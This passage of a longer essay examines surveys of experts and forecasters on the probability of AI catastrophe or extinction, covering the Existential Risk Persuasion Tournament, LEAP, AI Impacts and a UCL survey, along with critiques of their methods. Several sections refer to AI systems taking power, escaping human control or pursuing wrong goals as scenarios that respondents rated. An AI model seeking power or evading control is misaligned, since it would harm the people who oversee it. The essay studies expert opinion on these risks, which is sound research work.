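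The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This encourages participants to think carefully about what other careful people believe, but it does not test whether those beliefs are correct.

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the specialists, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and treats extinction from AI as one of its main concerns. The superforecasters may have had the opposite bias, since they earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years, when predicting little change is usually right. The public's answers were even less stable than either group's. In a related survey, ordinary people's median estimate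 of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers phrased the question differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to a summary of its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

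On the speed of AI progress, however, the superforecasters did worse. They had expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists had said 2030, but AI systems did it in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. (Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the finding supports his view, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow.) These errors undermine any low estimate of extinction risk that depended on AI staying weak for decades, though someone who was wrong about the speed of progress could still be right about extinction.

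### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly about what AI will do. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts, including 119 people who worked on AI policy and 68 economists, so not all of the experts build AI. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

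Narayanan is a co-author of that report. This need not conflict with his attack on p(doom), because the early surveys mostly asked about abilities and adoption over the next few years, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes on such questions. The Institute asked about catastrophe later, in the panel's ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and used almost the same definition as the tournament.

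The experts also gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In September, the Institute republished the experts' overall figures in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), alongside forecasts it had collected from four leading AI models.

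| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

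The tournament and the panel had different participants, so the drop from 12% to 5% does not mean that experts became less worried. The panel's 5% is far below the 25% median at the 2026 summit on existential security, where the guests were already worried and the question also counted permanent disempowerment. For a policymaker, 5% is still a large number. If the estimate is reliable, a 5% chance of killing at least 800 million people amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths.

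The most useful result is that the experts' estimate is five times as high for the rapid future as for the slow one in 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high in 2030. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. If Todd is right that experts keep underestimating the speed of progress, the panel's reasoning suggests that its overall estimate should move towards the one for the rapid future.

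Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Engineers outside the frontier companies could help to cause or prevent such disasters.

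Many of the panel's experts are also optimistic about AI. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which draws on a survey from a month earlier, reports that 57.5% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still give it a small chance of killing hundreds of millions of people, though the BCS letter treated these as opposing views.

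Using AI models as forecasters does not remove the statistical problem. The four models' estimates for a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model matched the superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but a benchmark can score only questions whose outcomes are known. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to learn how far the models' success carries over to less traditional questions.

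The definition of catastrophe can affect an estimate even more than the choice of forecaster. A panel of 272 experts for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. MIT used a different definition of catastrophe, so the two panels may disagree much less than these numbers suggest.

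## The AI Impacts surveys: what probability do researchers give to extinction?

The organisers of the 2023 letters counted the people who signed but not those who declined. A survey can do better by starting from a known list of people and reporting how many of them answered. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers this way in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its paper on the latest survey, summarises the respondents' view of advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

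The best-known result comes from the previous wave, in October 2023, when the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, which depend a good deal on how AI Impacts asked the question.

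### Who answered

AI Impacts sent the 2016 and 2022 surveys to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022, 738 people took part, a response rate of 17%. For 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and heard from 2,778. That was 15% of those it managed to contact, somewhat lower than the 2016 rate. The longer list doesn't seem to have changed the results much, since people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the whole sample.

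In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led all four waves, explains how the group tried to avoid hearing only from worried people. It wrote to each author individually, offered payment, sent reminders and described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk.

The survey took about 15 minutes, and each respondent received a random subset of the questions. Nearly everyone answered one general question about AI's long-run impact and one of three questions about extinction. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years. The rest had received one of the other two versions, but some critics concluded that they had skipped the question. Random assignment also makes the groups comparable, so any difference between their answers comes from the wording or from chance.

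The list covers people who publish research, so it would rarely include an engineer who adapts models for a hospital or a company researcher whose employer keeps the work secret.

### Four versions of the question

For the general question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as machines that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

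The three extinction questions did not ask anyone to assume that such machines would exist. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The last repeated the broad question but added "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these answers for 2023:

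| What respondents gave a probability for | Number of answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

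The 10% median for loss of control is odd because it is twice the median for the broad question. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together.

The difference between the two medians is probably mostly due to respondents choosing round numbers. If many people answer 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. On the broad question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. On the question about control, 51% did, so the median was 10%. A gap of four percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, doubled the median. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence that researchers fear loss of control in particular.

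### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose ten researchers give the probabilities 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 90%. The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is the total, 163, divided by ten, or 16.3%. If the most worried researcher had answered 30% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 10.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

The real answers are similarly skewed, with a minority of very high estimates pulling the mean above the median. The broad extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a benchmark for its own survey. For extinction within 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

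The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is useful to someone who has no idea which of the ten researchers to trust, because giving each an equal chance of being right produces a probability of 16.3%. A journalist could report either figure accurately, but readers would get quite different impressions of how frightened the field is.

The mean also depends on the question's format. On the general question, where respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, although the median was still 5%. Perhaps people who would otherwise have written 60% or 90% gave lower figures because they had to leave room for the good outcomes.

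### Optimists who allow for disaster

In 2023, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. In 2016, the medians were 20% and 5%.

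AI Impacts also asked how far concerns about future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This is consistent with a 5% estimate, because a researcher can think that most alarm about AI is confused and still see a real chance of disaster.

The researchers were more worried about some other harms than about extinction. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%) and dictators using AI to control their people (73%). A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. The question doesn't separate how likely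 a harm is from how bad it would be. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment had the same problem.

Respondents agreed more about safety research. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. AI Impacts defined it as research that mainly aims to minimise AI's potential risks, so support could come from people worried about biased hiring tools as well as those worried about extinction. In 2023, only half of the respondents saw bias among the examples, and this made no difference to their answers.

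AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument about the problem of alignment, that a highly advanced system will do precisely what people tell it to do, which may differ from what they really want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

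Respondents were split on the speed of AI development. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% somewhat or much faster progress. Many who gave extinction a 5% chance must therefore have been content for AI to continue at the same pace or speed up.

### ChatGPT did not make the average researcher more afraid

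AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey between June and August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next in October 2023, after the letters and after Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds. In 2022, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that date was 13 years earlier, at 2047.

The researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at its 2016 level of 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried as AI improved, but the surveys suggest their reaction was unusual.

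The 2022 and 2023 results aren't perfectly comparable. Only 73% of the people who began the 2022 survey finished it, against 95% in 2023, so drop-outs may have distorted the 2022 results. The two extinction questions in 2022 also had very small samples, of 149 and 162 answers.

Grace and colleagues cite two other surveys from the period that found a similar mixture of optimism and concern, though the figures varied. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

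### Did the questions lead people to worry?

Several researchers who were invited to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey criticised it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking for the probability of extinction in itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity.

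Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. AI Impacts also tested its questions by having people talk through their answers.

These are reasonable precautions, but all four versions of the question name extinction, so comparing them can't show how researchers would answer if the question didn't mention it. A later University College London survey asked an open question, and only 3% of researchers brought up extinction. The two results are compatible, because people can believe a danger is real but seldom think about it. Dietterich's objection shows that the 5% figure is poor evidence of what researchers consider urgent, but not that they were insincere when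 they gave it.

Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. This matters for the general question, because someone who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, would have to answer 10% even though the overall risk from them would be 5%. Grace's FAQ doesn't address this, but the results of the three extinction questions largely answer the objection, because those questions made no such assumption and their medians were just as high or higher. However, respondents had already answered questions about these machines by then, so some may have kept the assumption in mind.

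### A probability without a story

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. Van Erven complained that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" and left unclear what the AI would be able to do and when. Van Erven also called such vague ideas a smokescreen for more urgent problems.

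Grace answered the criticism about urgent problems by saying that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some support to her view as it applies to the public.

The complaint about mechanisms is harder to answer. A survey can ask about an outcome without naming a cause, but there are no past cases to compare the estimates with, so others can check an estimate mainly by looking at the reasoning behind it. AI Impacts did not ask respondents for that reasoning.

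Other answers suggest what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents were more doubtful about AI that seeks power. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. The decisive account depends on this behaviour, so at least some of the 5% probably reflects other fears, such as people misusing AI.

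Grace also acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. AI Impacts combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it wanted to include anything that would effectively end humanity's story. Some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster, and Grace thinks the share for extinction may be low. It is therefore wrong to report that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone, even if every respondent answered carefully.

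### Who chose to take part

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract more junior researchers, because people who get less email or are more eager to be heard would be more likely to respond. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

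Seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. The missing conferences limit the results, which describe technical machine learning researchers. People who study AI's effects on society might have answered differently.

With a response rate of 15%, the results could also have a more serious bias if people who fear AI were more likely to answer. Grace has several replies. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Few quit when it did, since 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been safety researchers. The median estimate among people who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" was also 5%.

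That last result is the strongest, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote it. There was some bias in both directions. Women were only about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Dietterich shows that some people decline because they dislike the questions. An informal poll that only a dozen people answered suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, but Grace thinks the share is unlikely to be that high.

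Even so, the exact median is less secure than Grace suggests, because a fairly small difference between the people who answered and those who didn't could push it below 5%. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 48% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%, and the median would drop below 5%.

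The finding that many researchers see a considerable risk is much more reliable. On the broad extinction question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If non-respondents were only half as likely to do so, the share among everyone contacted would still be about 27% (0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 23.5%). Such answers would be rare overall only if non-respondents held very different views from respondents, and AI Impacts found no sign of that.

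*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard, a strongly self-selected sample, gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

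### Does 5% mean 5%?

Respondents may also give a small round number when they mean "very unlikely". Someone whose real estimate is one in a million might answer 5% because it sounds low. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found evidence of this in its survey of the public. Estimates fell sharply when the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

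Grace doubts that AI researchers make this mistake often. A person who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all those answers were meant to express tiny chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave similar or slightly higher answers.

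Her reply is evidence against a true median of one in a million, but it doesn't show that 5% is precise. The jump from 5% to 10% between two of the wordings shows how coarse the scale is, and nobody knows what researchers would say if AI Impacts gave them the lightning example first.

The extinction estimates could also depend on how the question was worded, as the forecasts about timing did. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

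Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funders to pay for studies of each risk instead. Grace largely agrees about the quality of the forecasts. She calls them rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable, even setting aside that nobody can score a forecast of extinction. She still considers them useful because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the surveys refute that claim even if every number is badly wrong.

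Some critics also distrust the survey because Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. Grace answers that such money was easy to find and that much of it went to respondents, which would be a strange way to buy a biased result. The funders may have influenced the choice of subject, but AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers, so anyone can recalculate the medians.

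### Opinion before the advances of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 figures are now three years old, and even the 2024 wave came before the advances of the past two years, which many respondents expected to take much longer. The preprint of the 2023 results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gave a forecast of 22 years for AI that could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. That looks far too long after the Olympiad results of July 2025.

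If the same people were surveyed again today, they might not give higher odds of extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years without becoming more pessimistic. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, however, did give higher odds for a future with rapid progress.

Views on policy may have changed more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in November in which more than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion. People can also favour slower development because of many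 worries besides extinction.

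## The University College London survey: what worries researchers most?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what 3,718 researchers wrote when a team at University College London (UCL) asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This question let respondents choose the subject, whereas AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or something close to it. Only 3.4% of the answers to the UCL question were about existential risk.

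The UCL team are social scientists who study how science and technology develop. They object to surveys, including the one by AI Impacts, that treat AI researchers as forecasters, because they think a probability hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their concerns vary.

### Who answered

No list of AI researchers existed, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They took 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories (AI, machine learning, computer vision and language) and found 165,226 authors. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

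| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because they cite a standard formula that lets researchers count partly finished questionnaires. But the results describe only 4.3% of the people they invited.

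Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point, putting the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and her own survey's at 15%. She adds that the UCL team apparently left out 20% of the completed surveys and reported no effort to measure how non-respondents differed. Grace runs the rival survey, but the figures support her on the response rate and the exclusions. The UCL team kept only completed surveys from respondents who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which may explain why 1,058 were left out.

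With 3,718 answers, chance alone would rarely move a figure of 3.4% by more than about 0.6 points. But a large sample doesn't correct for differences between the small minority who replied and everyone else, and the team accepts that there was probably some self-selection.

The two surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in one journal, whereas the UCL list included scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the UCL respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or government. Respondents came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), though the survey was only in English.

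### What they wrote

The team first tried to sort the answers with software, but it didn't help much, so they did it by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and gave every answer up to three codes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer on this as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

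| Most common worries | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |

No single worry dominated. More researchers worried most about people exaggerating what AI can do than about existential risk, which ranked 16th. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue machine like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and feared what people would do with much more "stupid" AI.

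Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. But Karanam found that few of the people who wrote about misuse gave a specific example. Someone who wrote "bad actors" could have meant email fraudsters or terrorists engineering a virus, so some of these answers may be about a global catastrophe without mentioning one.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, the 87% is made up of 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who thought the two were about equal. Another 9% saw more risks.

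### How many were worried about losing control?

The existential risk category includes answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Four other categories cover related fears: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%), which the team defines as a loss of human agency or meaning. Together with existential risk, they add up to 12.0%.

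That is an upper limit, because an answer with three codes would count three times. With the most overlap the coding rules allow, the total would be only 4% of respondents. The four misuse categories suggest that the true figure is closer to the upper limit. Their shares add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers had at least one of these codes, so few answers had more than one. With similar overlap, the total for the five categories would be about 11%. But the overlap could easily be larger, since someone who writes about extinction is quite likely to mention control as well.

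Even 12% may be too high. The team's example of an answer about advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't express a fear of extinction. Someone worried about alignment might also have been thinking of a medical system that pursues the wrong target. But the 3.4% figure is too narrow to compare with the AI Impacts result, because that survey's question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

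The answers are also hard to interpret because several of the most common worries are part of the accumulative account of catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, misinformation and mass unemployment both help to bring down civilisation. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" might have meant a spoiled election or a society too divided to survive a crisis, and the survey's categories don't show which.

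### How 5% and 3% can both be true

A computer vision researcher might think it almost certain that deepfakes will disrupt an election in her country within ten years, and put the chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity at 5%. She could then honestly answer "5%" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction and "deepfakes" when the UCL team asks what one thing worries her most.

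If every researcher were like Lena, AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would find that nobody worried most about existential risk. The AI Impacts question measures how likely researchers think extinction is, while the UCL question measures what worries them most.

Respondents to the UCL survey also ticked possible harms on a list, and Tech Brew reports that 77% of them chose misinformation and fake news. Only 8.8% gave misinformation as their greatest worry in the open question. A reader who saw only the 8.8% figure might conclude that researchers hardly care about fake news.

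If Lena really believes there is a 5% chance of extinction, it still seems odd that this isn't her greatest worry, since in expected deaths it is far worse than a disrupted election. Perhaps she picked a small round number without meaning it, as critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect. But people don't usually worry in proportion to expected deaths. They tend to worry more about things that are close and likely, or that they can do something about.

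*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an AI academic, describes a similar gap between belief and behaviour in some researchers, who say that AI will surely soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". The 3% therefore casts some doubt on how firmly researchers hold their 5% estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates are insincere.

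Both ways of asking can influence the result. Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American that a question about extinction promotes the idea. His complaint doesn't apply to the UCL question, but that question allowed only "one thing", so the results leave out respondents' second and third worries.

Experts may give more mixed answers when they see a list of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on MIT's panel of 272 experts, lists weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, concentrated power and false information among the most important risks. Similarly, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they worried more about people using AI to harm others.

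### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

When the UCL team asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI or give a date, so someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both have agreed.

About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues don't make clear whether they combined the two categories or found similar figures for each. Similar figures for each would fit the overall results better. Those who agreed and those who disagreed would together contribute about 2.8 percentage points to the overall share (5% of 51% plus 1% of 24%). That leaves a plausible amount for the undecided group if the overall share is 3.4% or 4.0%, but probably not if it is the sum of the two.

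People who expect AGI are understandably more afraid of it, since a researcher who thinks machines will never match human ability has little reason to fear that one will take over. But about 95% of the people who thought AGI inevitable named a different worry. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, according to Tech Brew, to think that its benefits outweigh its risks.

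Part of the gap may exist because respondents were limited to one worry. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who did, and someone who answered "hype" usually had no room to name anything else. This might also help explain why those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to mention privacy (5% against 2%), which has no obvious connection with AGI. The team warns that its statistical test can show a difference between the groups but not its cause.

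Using a phrase from Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. The worries about misuse and jobs fit that description, but the answers about AGI fit it less well. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and many of them presumably saw it as more than an ordinary technology.

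### Three other surveys

In 2025 the AAAI, the scientific society whose presidents had replied to the pause letter, asked its members a narrower question about AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is consistent with the 51% in the UCL survey, because a researcher can doubt today's methods and still expect somebody to find better ones.

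Doubts about scaling are a good reason to expect AGI to take longer, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since AGI built by another method could be just as hard to control. Given a choice, 77% of the AAAI members surveyed would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

Some of that doubt may have faded. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* says researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for having promised too much. According to the essay, academics are generally still somewhat cautious about predicting the future, but AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed. The essay adds that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. This is one academic's impression, but it differs from the mood in the AAAI survey.

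Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) looked at how perceptions of risk and benefit go together. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, then compared them with the public. O’Donovan and colleagues give the results:

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
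| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists surveyed by Bao and co-authors expected AI to bring both great benefits and great risks. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits at least matched the risks, but people could call the two balanced whether they thought both were tiny or both were enormous. Bao and co-authors' results suggest that many researchers expect both to be large, so the 87% is poor evidence that they consider AI safe. However, the Bao survey had a response rate of 8%, so it may also have attracted people with stronger opinions.

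The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the public also found that the experts were more positive about AI's effects, though both groups wanted more regulation. The UCL respondents were optimistic too, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Neither result shows support for a particular law or for rules aimed at preventing extinction.

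### How people used the 3% figure

Tech Brew reported early results from the UCL survey in April 2025 and warned that the respondents had answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Some later accounts of the survey did not say when it was conducted.

Karanam wrote about the 3% for Responsible AI UK, a research programme, about a month after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The article's full title answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not", and Karanam does not mention when the researchers replied. The text is otherwise more careful than the title. Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Similar shares of researchers in universities and companies named existential risk, which Karanam takes as a sign that the idea had spread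 beyond a Silicon Valley niche.

The March 2026 paper gives the survey dates in its methods section but not in its abstract, so a reader who saw only the abstract could easily think the answers were new. The answers were 21 months old in April 2026, when *Nature* used the 3% figure in a news article by Elizabeth Gibney headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?"

A few days later, Intelligibberish published a blog post about the *Nature* article and the survey, titled *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline leaves out the word "most", which turns the finding into a claim about how many researchers worry at all, something the team had not measured. The post also described the respondents as the people "actually building the systems", although more than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

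O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also use the survey to argue that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". But a list of researchers' greatest worries isn't enough to decide what governments should spend money on. Few doctors would name a new pandemic as their greatest worry at work, but a health ministry should still prepare for one. The recommendation also needs evidence that extinction is unlikely, or that nothing useful can be done about it yet, and the survey covered neither.

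Opinion may have changed since 2024, when about 40% of the UCL respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Even if researchers now fear extinction more, the share who name it as their biggest worry might not have risen much above 3%, because they may also worry more about jobs and cyberattacks.

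## Severin Field's studies: why do experts disagree?

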